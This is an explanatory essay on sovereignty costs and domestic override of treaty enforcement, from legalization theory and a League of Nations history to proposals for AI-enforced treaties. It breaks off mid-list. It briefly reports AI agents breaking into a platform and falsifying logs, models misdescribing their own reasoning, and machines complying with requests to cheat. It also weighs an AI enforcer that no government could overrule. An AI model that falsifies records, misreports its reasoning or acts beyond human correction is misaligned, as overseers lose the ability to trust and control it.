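# Sovereignty costs and domestic consent to treaties enforced by an AI system

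## What a state gives up when others enforce its treaties

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties have nothing comparable to the courts and police that enforce domestic statutes, so a state harmed by another's breach must usually press its claim through diplomacy or retaliate in a measured way, such as by suspending aid or withdrawing a trade concession. In a smaller number of treaties, the parties give an outside body, such as a court or a council, the power to decide who has broken the rules and what the consequences are. Governments that do so generally keep some means of stopping that body.

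Would a state ratify a treaty whose penalties its own institutions could not stop? For most of the last century, this question was about leagues and courts. It now also applies to proposals for an AI system that would find breaches and apply penalties, and that no parliament, court or government could overrule. An answer has to start with the older cases and the terms that lawyers and political scientists use to compare them.

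### Binding, precise, and applied by whom

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how legalized an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state, which opens the state's conduct to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far states have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. None of them measures compliance, so states may still break a highly legalized treaty.

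Delegation matters most for enforcement, and Abbott and colleagues grade it on two scales, one for settling disputes and one for carrying out the rules. The first runs from pure political bargaining through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration to courts with general jurisdiction and binding rulings. The second runs from a forum for negotiation to binding regulations with centralized enforcement. An AI system that both decides whether a state has broken a treaty and applies the penalty would stand at or near the top of both scales.

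In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) abbreviate the three dimensions, obligation, precision and delegation, as O, P and D. A capital letter marks a high level, a small letter a moderate one and a dash a low one, so {O,P,D} stands for a treaty with binding obligations, precise rules and a strong third party to apply them. A small d covers a body that gathers information, monitors, or arbitrates without binding anyone, while a capital D requires strong powers to adjudicate or independent administrative power. Few institutions come close to {O,P,D}, which Abbott and Snidal call hard legalization, and most international law is softer on at least one dimension.

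The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is coded {O,P,–} because it binds its parties and is quite precise but delegates almost no authority to anyone. The obligation is qualified, since each party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests", and nobody else gets to judge whether they have. Abbott and colleagues treat this clause, which most later arms control agreements copied word for word, as a way of softening the obligation, but they still class the US–Soviet arms treaties as high in obligation.

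### What delegation costs and what it buys

A sovereignty cost is the control over its own decisions that a state loses when it accepts a binding agreement or an outside authority. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2008) quotes Abbott and Snidal's range of these costs. The mildest is a different outcome on some issue, a greater one is the loss of authority over a whole area of policy, and the most severe is a more fundamental encroachment on the state's sovereignty.

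Delegation pushes a state along that range because the state, which would know roughly what it had promised if it accepted only a rule, also agrees to live with decisions that nobody has made yet. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) distinguishes two losses. The body's decisions displace the state's own, and the resulting policy is a compromise with other members and with the body's staff, who may have preferences of their own. Vague wording makes matters worse, because a state that could otherwise interpret a loose rule for itself must accept the court's interpretation once a court has the last word. That is why the United States, at the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence.

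Sovereignty costs also vary with subject matter. According to Knowt's *Abbot Snidle*, a student's notes on Abbott and Snidal's article, the two hold that these costs are higher in national security and lower in technical matters. Practice fits the claim fairly well. Bradley and Kelley describe delegations over air-traffic rules and postal cooperation as relatively uncontroversial and low in sovereignty costs, while the arms control treaties of the Cold War delegated almost nothing. The likely reason is that a government can live with a bad ruling on postal rates until it gets the rule changed, whereas a mistaken finding about weapons may immediately expose it to an enemy. The UN Security Council is the major exception. It can bind states and use force under a phrase as broad as "threat to the peace", though the five strongest victors of 1945 kept a veto there.

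States accept these losses of sovereignty because they get something in return. A state's promise is more credible when an outsider will check compliance and perhaps punish a breach, because the state then has less to gain by breaking it. Delegation also reduces bargaining, since no treaty foresees every case and a standing body can fill the gaps without the parties having to renegotiate.

Beyond some point, more enforcement is against the treaty parties' own interests. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, point out that damages for breach of an ordinary contract move from one party to the other, so the parties together lose nothing. Most penalties between states do cause a net loss. A violator's lost reputation does not compensate the victim, and retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Harder law therefore deters some breaches but makes the remaining ones more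 damaging to the parties as a group. States do better with a softer, non-binding agreement when this added damage exceeds the gain from deterrence. An enforcer that never waived a penalty would increase both the damage and the gain, and whether the gain exceeded the damage would depend on how often states broke the rules by accident or under pressure they could not resist.

### Consent as an exercise of sovereignty

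Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, thinks much of the concern about lost sovereignty is exaggerated. She is responding to American scholars, called the New Sovereigntists by their critics, who hold that international law takes authority from domestic lawmakers and gives it to distant officials. She replies that no international court or commission gains authority over a state by treaty until the state's own authorities consent, and that in nearly all cases the state can later revoke that authority. Delegation is therefore one way a state uses its own authority. Since states can leave the World Trade Organization (WTO), she concludes that membership has not meaningfully reduced their sovereignty.

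Consent settles whether a state was entitled to take on a sovereignty cost, but the state still bears that cost. A government that loses a WTO case has to change its policy, suffer retaliation or give up its membership altogether, and a formal right to leave is of little use when so much else depends on staying. Bradley and Kelley make this point about the euro and about the European Court of Human Rights, which a state can hardly leave without also leaving the Council of Europe.

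Hathaway herself raises harder questions about who consents. A government may use a treaty to obtain policies that its legislature would refuse. She cites research in which governments that face more domestic actors able to block legislation are more likely to seek agreements with the International Monetary Fund. The state that must obey a treaty may also have changed since it agreed. By her count, the 187 states that had some form of constitutional regime when she wrote had adopted entirely new constitutions 261 times since 1960. She answers that constitutions bind later generations too, and that most treaties, like most constitutions, contain a procedure for undoing them. She thinks leaving may harm a state, but it must be possible. Treaties that forbid it "stand in tension with the principle of state sovereignty", which she supposes is why they are so rare. Her defence therefore covers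 an enforcer only if a state can leave it, even at some harm to itself.

How much sovereignty a state gives up depends on what authority it grants. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight kinds of authority: to legislate, adjudicate, regulate, monitor and enforce, set agendas, research and advise, implement policy, and delegate further. They grade each grant by its legal effect and by the independence of the body that receives it. Legal effect is high when the body's decisions bind states and are backed by enforcement. By this measure, the Security Council and the International Criminal Court rank above the WTO, where only the winning state can impose sanctions, and the WTO ranks above the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has no direct means of enforcing its judgments. The body's independence depends on how loosely the states have worded its mandate, how closely they oversee it, whether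 it can act without them, who pays for it, and how easily they can leave or renegotiate.

The typology corrects a weakness in the {O,P,D} code, which records how much authority a state has handed over but not whether the state can obstruct enforcement afterwards. Abbott and colleagues place the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, the European human rights convention and the International Criminal Court in the same class, high on all three dimensions. Yet a government that wants to stop enforcement against itself has quite different means of doing so in each.

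### Five ways to stop an enforcer

A domestic override is any power that lets a state's own parliament, court or government stop enforcement against that state. It takes five main forms.

1. The state judges the breach itself. Large numbers of the states that ratified the Genocide Convention entered reservations to the clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, as Hathaway notes; either they rejected it outright or they insisted that no case go there without their express consent.
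2. The state blocks the enforcer's staff or funds. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organization reformed. Iran and the United States did the opposite for the tribunal that settled claims between them: they set money aside for it in advance, so that it could work as independently as possible.
3. The state refuses to carry out a ruling at home. National courts do not usually treat ICJ judgments as directly enforceable, and Bradley and Kelley found in 2008 that the Security Council had never enforced one. Refusal is much harder against the European Court of Justice, whose rulings national judges apply themselves.
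4. The state passes a later contrary law. The US Supreme Court held in 1888 that when a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, the later one prevails. The treaty still binds the country internationally, and other states may retaliate.
5. The state withdraws. The United States did this in 2005, when it left the protocol that let the ICJ settle disputes about consular relations. The UN Charter has no exit clause, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state may not, as a rule, walk out of a treaty that is silent on the matter.

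Refusal at home and contrary legislation work only where the penalty has to pass through the state's own officials or courts. Congress can repeal a treaty's domestic effect, but not a tariff that another government imposes in return. Withdrawal often comes with a notice period, during which the enforcer may continue to act. The question for each historical case, from the League of Nations to Africa's regional courts, is which of the five survived on paper and in practice.

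### Getting a treaty through at home

A state can most easily refuse an enforcer before it joins a treaty. A government's signature settles the text, but the state becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, after whatever procedure its own law prescribes. Ratification may come years after signing, or never. President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but stopped seeking Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan announced in 1982 that he would not seek ratification either. Guzman and Meyer relate that both countries nonetheless kept to the treaty's limits for several years, each on condition that the other did.

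International law lets each state decide how it consents to treaties. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the House of Representatives does not vote on it. Hathaway found that this is unusual, and that the vast majority of states approve treaties through much the same process as ordinary laws. With all hundred senators voting, 34 can block a treaty that a majority of both houses would have passed as a statute.

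In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments at one table and with its own legislators, parties and interest groups at another, and a deal has to pass at both. In a hypothetical example of how this affects enforcement, states A and B are negotiating limits on a dangerous technology. A needs 67 of 100 votes to ratify and B needs 51.

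| Design of the treaty | Votes in A (67 needed) | Votes in B (51 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state judges its own compliance | 48 | 63 |
| Inspectors report, each state decides what to do | 64 | 60 |
| A court rules, each state carries out the ruling | 71 | 54 |
| An outside body applies penalties, states may withdraw | 68 | 47 |
| An outside body applies penalties, no withdrawal | 52 | 31 |

Many legislators in A distrust B's promises, so stronger enforcement wins votes there until worries about sovereignty outweigh that distrust. In B, every step towards enforcement loses votes. A would ratify the court or the outside body with a right of withdrawal, and B would ratify anything up to the court. Putnam calls the set of deals a country would ratify its win-set, and these two win-sets overlap only at the court. If A needed only a simple majority, the inspectors would also pass in both countries.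 The high threshold makes agreement less likely, but it helps A's negotiators, who can truthfully say that their Senate would reject anything as weak as inspections.

A small drop in support can eliminate the overlap. Suppose the treaty loses four votes in B because of an unpopular judgment by some other international court. Support for the proposed court falls to 50, and no design can now pass in both countries, although both governments still want a treaty and neither has changed its negotiating position.

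## Proposals for agreements enforced by AI

Treaties enforced by AI have only been proposed so far, and the proposals differ most in who could stop the software. In one, each government keeps its own AI agents, which refuse orders that would breach the treaty. In another, rival states build an AI system together, give it control of weapons and let it punish any that cheat. A more conventional plan leaves enforcement to people, who use technical monitoring to see what other states are doing.

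### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own from instructions in ordinary language. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that governments will use such agents widely, in fields from logistics to intelligence and military planning. It proposes that states build them to obey officials' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. The idea adapts an earlier proposal for agents that obey domestic law.

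The article sketches how this could work with models that write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose an official tells an agent to start a training run that may exceed a treaty's limit. The agent checks whether the goal, or any step towards it, raises a treaty problem. If so, it finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely its conduct is to be a breach and compares the estimate with a level of "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty itself might define. Above that level it refuses, and may suggest another course. States would presumably negotiate over the level as they do over any other limit, since an agent that tolerates a 30 per cent chance of breach leaves its government far more room to act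 than one that tolerates only 5 per cent.

If the training holds, the official cannot argue the agent out of its refusal, but the government can give the job to human staff or quietly retrain the agents. It can also run a different model in another department, a loophole the article acknowledges. Each party would therefore have to verify that the other's agents still have the treaty built in. The article suggests that a state leading in AI could make a "nearly irrevocable" promise to share the benefits with others, but the promise would be that binding only while the state could not replace its agents with more obedient ones.

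That promise is meant to address one of two political hurdles that the article identifies. A state that lags in AI might accept limits in return for a share of later gains, then find that the leader has grown too strong to be forced to share them. The other hurdle is monitoring, because a state may have to expose military or commercial secrets to prove that it uses its AI lawfully. This problem has caused arms control agreements to fail before. Agents that police themselves should need fewer inspections, though checking which model a rival is running would still require some intrusion.

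Agents without such limits would make treaties harder to keep. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might breach a treaty on its own initiative because it judged the breach useful. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and might assume that the government had. Human officials sometimes refuse or leak unlawful orders, and they have reason to fear prosecution. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

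*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a treaty-following agent's acts should count as acts of the state that deployed it. It proposes reading the standard rules on state responsibility this way. Those rules were drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The paper rejects legal personhood for the agents as superfluous and possibly counterproductive. The scheme could work without settling who is responsible for the agents' acts, but it would be weaker. Treating those acts as the state's own keeps the treaty an agreement between states, because a government could not escape liability by blaming its software, and injured states could respond with countermeasures.

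The evidence on whether agents can interpret treaties well enough is mixed. Experimenters anonymously entered AI-written pleadings in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the pleadings earned average to superior scores, though judges found the legal analysis thin. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law and gave plausible answers, but questioning showed that they had not used the method. A treaty partner needs an agent's written reasoning to match what the agent actually did, and newer models will not necessarily meet that need, even though they will probably argue better.

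### A jointly built AI that holds the weapons

The case for a much stronger enforcer begins with a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon made prominent in the 1990s. War is destructive, so there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Wars happen anyway, partly because states hide what they know about their own strength and partly because they cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement.

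An example illustrates the second reason. Two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. State A has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35. But B is growing, and in a few years A's chance of winning will have fallen to 40 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 50 to B, so B will accept nothing less and A can keep at most 50. Leaving aside what A would gain in the meantime, A does better to fight now for 60 than to wait. This is a version of the Thucydides trap, named after the Greek historian who described Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

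Inside a country, the state solves the problem by punishing people who break their contracts. The American states created an enforcer over themselves when they federated, and the members of the European Union have partly done so. Rival great powers have never trusted any world body with enough force to enforce agreements between them. Advocates of a jointly built AI think it could do this, because it might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. It would hold weapons and use them against a state that broke the agreement.

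The example also shows why a domestic override would defeat the purpose. B is the state that will want to reopen the bargain, so A could not rely on an enforcer that B's government could switch off.

AI systems must be able to construct and verify such a settlement, and leaders must trust them. Verification is hard because inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not reveal how it will act, and one side might sabotage a jointly trained system. Advocates answer that the parties need only enough assurance to prefer the deal to the alternative. AI systems could train the enforcer jointly, inspect each other's weights or keep them in joint custody.

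On this argument, leaders will come to trust AI through everyday reliance, as armies and economies automate and critical functions depend on it. The same systems will negotiate the settlement, explain why it beats the alternative and perhaps enforce it. A leader need not trust them completely to accept the deal, only think it better than fighting a preventive war or being outgunned within months.

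This step is the least convincing. A leader who relies on an AI system every day can normally correct or replace it, so confidence gained that way is little evidence that a system nobody can replace would be trustworthy. The AI advisers would also be recommending a transfer of power to systems like themselves, which is a good reason for a parliament to want another opinion. Recent incidents also weaken the case. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. An AI system that punishes states based on logs would have to be above suspicion of falsifying them.

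Even advocates warn that a successful settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everyone else and make the result permanent. The advocates also expect small agreements to grow quickly into comprehensive ones, because parties that have found an acceptable division will want to fix it for good. Governments have long used treaties to restrict their successors, but those successors could usually withdraw if they accepted the consequences. Later governments, and the citizens who elected them, could not withdraw from a treaty enforced by AI.

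### People enforcing with technical help

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, expects superintelligent AI built by present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop AI development short of superintelligence by limiting the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, a chip's basic arithmetic steps.

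The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must both be on site and either of whom can refuse. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small operators could not cheat quickly.

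People hold the decisive powers. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections, all by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and can order a training run to pause. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General who leads this body, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions.

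If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto approval. Inaction therefore ends the change, whereas under reversed voting a measure stands unless states vote to stop it.

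The veto protects the two strongest parties from the enforcement system they would run. Read literally, it would let the United States cancel an order to pause an American training run, and China cancel an order to pause a Chinese one. A Council member could also block its own punishment. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged account of the draft's fifteen articles, the Council may confirm a violation and then call for sanctions or the surrender of hardware, but it must act unanimously. Penalties against a Council member would therefore have to come from other members and parties acting on their own. The draft authorizes trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, subject to later review by the Council.

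Every other party would have far less protection. A country outside the Council has no veto and must accept whatever the United States and China agree on. Like any party, it may withdraw, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must cooperate while the Council and the technical body make sure that it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose approaching it in stages. In MIRI's description of how that might go, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. Negotiated limits would come later.

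### Where governments stand

Official statements in 2026 have proposed much less than any of these designs. The broadest came on 21 September, when Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany and Ireland among the countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the call. The institution might monitor, but the call does not propose giving it power to punish anyone.

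The call is also not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the 22 leaders who backed it did not include those of the United States, China, Britain or France.

The United States objected to the whole approach. A day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator at the Security Council on 23 September. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) contrasts this with the position of China's ambassador, Fu Cong, who asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation.

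The United States and China have preferred to talk to each other. During Xi Jinping's state visit, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one keeps "AI".

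VOA (2026) reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, while nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then set a threshold for notifying the other side.

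Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, but insisted that competition over AI would continue (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

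So far the agreement rests largely on his word. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

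Trump has since spoken of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they do not destroy trillions of dollars in value. Frudd (2026) also notes in *Bessent* that in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Taken at face value, the Shenzhen understanding rules out a jointly built AI that decides by itself when to use weapons. It does not obviously apply to an AI agent that refuses an order, or to software that switches off computer chips without firing weapons.

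### The specimen agreement

The specimen agreement, an invented treaty, puts that last possibility in a form that a legislature could vote on. Two states agree that for ten years neither will allow any single AI training run to exceed a fixed amount of computation. Monitors on the chips in both countries record each chip's activity. An AI enforcer reads the records, decides whether a run has broken the cap and, if it has, shuts down the chips concerned for 90 days. The agreement optimistically assumes that the monitors and the remote switch work. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged remote verification of chips to be at an early stage.

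The treaty comes in three versions.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the enforcer finds a breach | It shuts down the chips | It shuts down the chips | It reports to both governments |
| Days 1 to 30 | Nobody can restart them | Nobody can restart them | Each government decides what to do |
| Days 31 to 90 | Nobody can restart them | The legislature of the state concerned may suspend enforcement | Each government decides what to do |
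| Domestic override | None, including withdrawal | A vote of the legislature after 30 days | Complete |

For ten years, Version A closes all five routes by which a state can stop an enforcer. Version B gives the enforcer a month in which nobody can interfere. Version C hands over only monitoring.

Speed is the main argument for letting software act alone. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, a facility with 10,000 H100 chips could finish a run that large in about 28 hours at full speed, or in less than two and a half days at half speed. The MIRI draft gives a state five days just to answer an inquiry. A report under version C would often arrive after the forbidden model had been trained, but an enforcer that could switch off the chips within hours might stop the training first.

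The penalty is also severe, because in 90 days the same facility could have done about 77 runs at the cap. If the legislature restored the chips as soon as version B allowed, the loss would fall to about 26 runs.

Suppose a laboratory trains two models, each with 6 × 10²³ operations, and copies some intermediate results from one to the other. Each run is legal by itself, but together they exceed the cap. Whether they count as a single run depends on how the enforcer reads the treaty, and lawyers could argue either side. Under version C, the two governments would dispute the reading while the chips kept running. Under version B, the laboratory would lose at least a month, after which its legislature could accept the reading or suspend enforcement. Under version A, the enforcer's reading would stand even if every judge and legislator in both countries thought it wrong.

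## Automatic sanctions under the League of Nations, 1919–1938

The League of Nations was the first organisation whose members promised to punish any member that went to war in breach of its rules. The victors of the First World War negotiated its founding treaty, the Covenant, in Paris in 1919 and made it the first part of their peace treaty with Germany. Each member had one vote in the League's Assembly, and a smaller Council included the great powers. The Covenant's penalties, set out in Article 16, came closer to automatic enforcement than anything governments had accepted before. Members weakened the article within two years, applied it half-heartedly once, and had largely disowned it by 1938.

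### What Article 16 made automatic

The Covenant did not ban war altogether. Members with a serious dispute had to take it to arbitrators, a court or the Council, and wait three months after the result before fighting. They could not attack a state that complied with an award or with a Council report that everyone on the Council except the parties to the dispute had agreed to. If the Council could not agree on such a report, members kept the right to do whatever they considered necessary, including going to war once the three months had passed.

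Article 16 applied to a member that went to war without following these rules. According to the annotated text in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, such a state was "ipso facto", or by that very fact, deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members. They undertook to do three things "immediately":

- cut off all trade and financial relations with it;
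- forbid all dealings between their own nationals and its nationals;
- prevent financial, commercial and personal dealings between its nationals and those of any other state, even one outside the League.

The third promise was the most ambitious, since keeping it could mean stopping the ships of countries that had never joined.

On paper, these duties needed no vote, and members could not choose how severe the penalty would be. But the article did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. The League also had no customs officers, banks or navy, so each government had to impose the boycott through its own laws and officials. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the obligation was high and the penalty quite precise, but there was very little delegation.

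Military force was not automatic. The Council had a duty to "recommend" what forces each government should contribute, but a government could decline. Council decisions normally needed the agreement of every member present. Members also promised to share the economic losses from a boycott and to let cooperating troops cross their territory. The Council could expel a member that broke the Covenant, and the accused member had no veto. The League used this power once, expelling the Soviet Union in December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet attack on Finland.

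### The Senate and the right of Congress to decide

President Woodrow Wilson, who had pushed for the League in Paris, needed two-thirds of the US Senate to approve the treaty. Much of the opposition concerned Article 10, in which members promised to "respect and preserve" each other's territory and independence against attack. The Council would "advise upon" how to keep this promise. Senators feared that the article would commit American soldiers to wars that Congress had not approved.

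Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican Senate majority leader, proposed ratifying the treaty with fourteen reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) sets out in full. Under the second, the United States accepted no obligation under Article 10, and no obligation to use its forces under any other article, unless Congress approved it in the particular case. The eleventh allowed the United States, despite the boycott in Article 16, to let nationals of an offending state who lived outside it keep doing business with Americans. Others made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations when it left the League, and made its contributions depend on Congress appropriating the money.

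Lodge based his argument on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. A treaty that counted aggression anywhere as an act of war against the United States seemed to make that decision in advance. Wilson replied to the Senate's foreign relations committee, in the hearing printed as the U.S. Senate's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), that he could not understand the doubts about what the Covenant meant. He described Article 10 as a moral obligation rather than a legal one, and pointed out that the Council could only give advice, and only by a unanimous vote that included the American member. If Congress was already free to refuse, a reservation confirming this would have conceded little, yet Wilson told Democratic senators that ratifying with Lodge's conditions would amount to "nullification of the treaty".

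Joseph Robinson, a Democrat, thought that the reservation on Article 10 would remove one of the League's main means of preventing war. William Borah, a Republican who wanted no League at all, objected that the reservation would do too little. He predicted that once an American delegate had voted for action in Geneva, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it. He also distrusted the unanimity rule, because powerful states could always trade concessions until everybody agreed, and he cited the decision in Paris to give Japan the German rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. Borah's objection applies to any domestic override that is too embarrassing or politically damaging to use. But it was a prediction, and the Senate gave little sign in 1919 that it was afraid to refuse.

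On 13 November 1919, every Republican and four Democrats voted for the Article 10 reservation, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Tack Reservation on to Article Ten*. The Senate voted on the treaty three times over the next four months, and Finch (1920) records the results in *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate*.

| Date | Treaty put to the vote | For | Against | Votes needed |
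|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

Before the last vote, senators made the Article 10 reservation stricter. On 15 March they adopted, by 56 votes to 26, a version that denied any obligation to use American forces or resources unless Congress ordered it (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*, 1920). Three days later, by 54 to 26, they approved wording that also covered "any form of economic discrimination", to give Congress the same control over boycotts as over war (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*, 1920).

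In the Senate, the treaty won a simple majority only with reservations, and even then it fell seven votes short of two-thirds. Most senators were therefore willing to join a League whose penalties Congress could refuse to apply. The votes are only a rough measure of opinion on sanctions, because senators were judging the whole peace settlement and many disliked Wilson or sided with him out of loyalty. Some of the votes against the reservations came from Democrats who wanted a stronger League. Ratification with reservations would also have required at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan to accept them.

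The United States made a separate peace with Germany in 1921. Under that treaty, no League action could bind the United States without its express consent.

### Each member decides for itself

The United States' absence from the League made a total boycott much harder for members. Those that cut off an aggressor would either have to stop American merchants from trading with it or lose the business to them. The Council appointed a commission to study the problem, and on 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply Article 16. *Economic Sanctions*, in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive Papers Past, reproduces the resolutions.

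| | Article 16 as ratified | The 1921 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there is a breach? | Nobody named | Each member, after hearing the Council's opinion |
| When does the boycott begin? | Immediately | On a date the Council recommends, with delays for some states |
| How complete is it? | All trade, finance and personal dealings | A joint plan for each case, which may become stricter in stages |
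| Does it mean war? | The breach counts as an act of war against every member | Members may treat it as war but need not |
| Who is cut off? | The offending state's nationals | People living in the offending state |

The fourth resolution made it "the duty of each member of the League to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. It added that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty. A government that found a breach was therefore legally bound to act, but one that did not want to act could decline to find a breach, and no court or council could overrule it.

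Two years earlier, senators had used Lodge's eleventh reservation to exempt an offending state's nationals who lived elsewhere from the boycott. The League now exempted them too, by making residence the test rather than nationality. It also moved towards the Senate's view of Article 10. In 1923 a large majority in the Assembly supported an interpretation that would have let each member's constitutional authorities decide how far to use its forces. Only Persia voted against it, which prevented its adoption under the unanimity rule.

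The Assembly had meant the resolutions to be provisional. It also proposed formal amendments to Article 16, but too few members ratified them, so the Covenant kept its original wording while the League followed the softer reading. Parliaments that had ratified immediate and total sanctions never had to vote on replacing them with a graduated boycott. In the last resolution, the Assembly instructed the Council to urge governments to prepare the necessary laws, since few could cut off trade at short notice without them.

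### Manchuria, 1931–33

The first serious test of the new rules came when Japan's army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton. On 24 February 1933, seventeen months after the attack began, the Assembly adopted a resolution that found against Japan. Only Japan voted against it, and that vote did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute. The Assembly set up a committee to coordinate a policy of not recognising the regime Japan had created. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

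No member applied Article 16 against Japan. Neither Japan nor China had declared war, and the Assembly did not formally find that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant. The lack of a declaration gave governments a legal reason to avoid the article but did not compel them to. Under the 1921 resolutions, any member could have reached its own finding and stopped trading with Japan.

Governments had strong political reasons not to boycott Japan. It was a naval power far from Europe, the Depression had made governments reluctant to lose exports, and the United States, Japan's largest customer, was under no obligation to join a boycott. Britain had the most to lose from a war in Asia and little wish to fight one.

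### Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, also without declaring war. This time the Council took only four days to find that a member had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* reports that the Assembly then endorsed the finding by fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining. Italy's vote could not block sanctions because, under the 1921 resolutions, each government was announcing its own conclusion, so unanimity was not required. Leaving the judgement to individual members also made it easier for them to avoid imposing sanctions.

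A committee of members worked out five proposals in October. They covered:

1. a ban on selling arms to Italy;
2. a ban on loans and credit;
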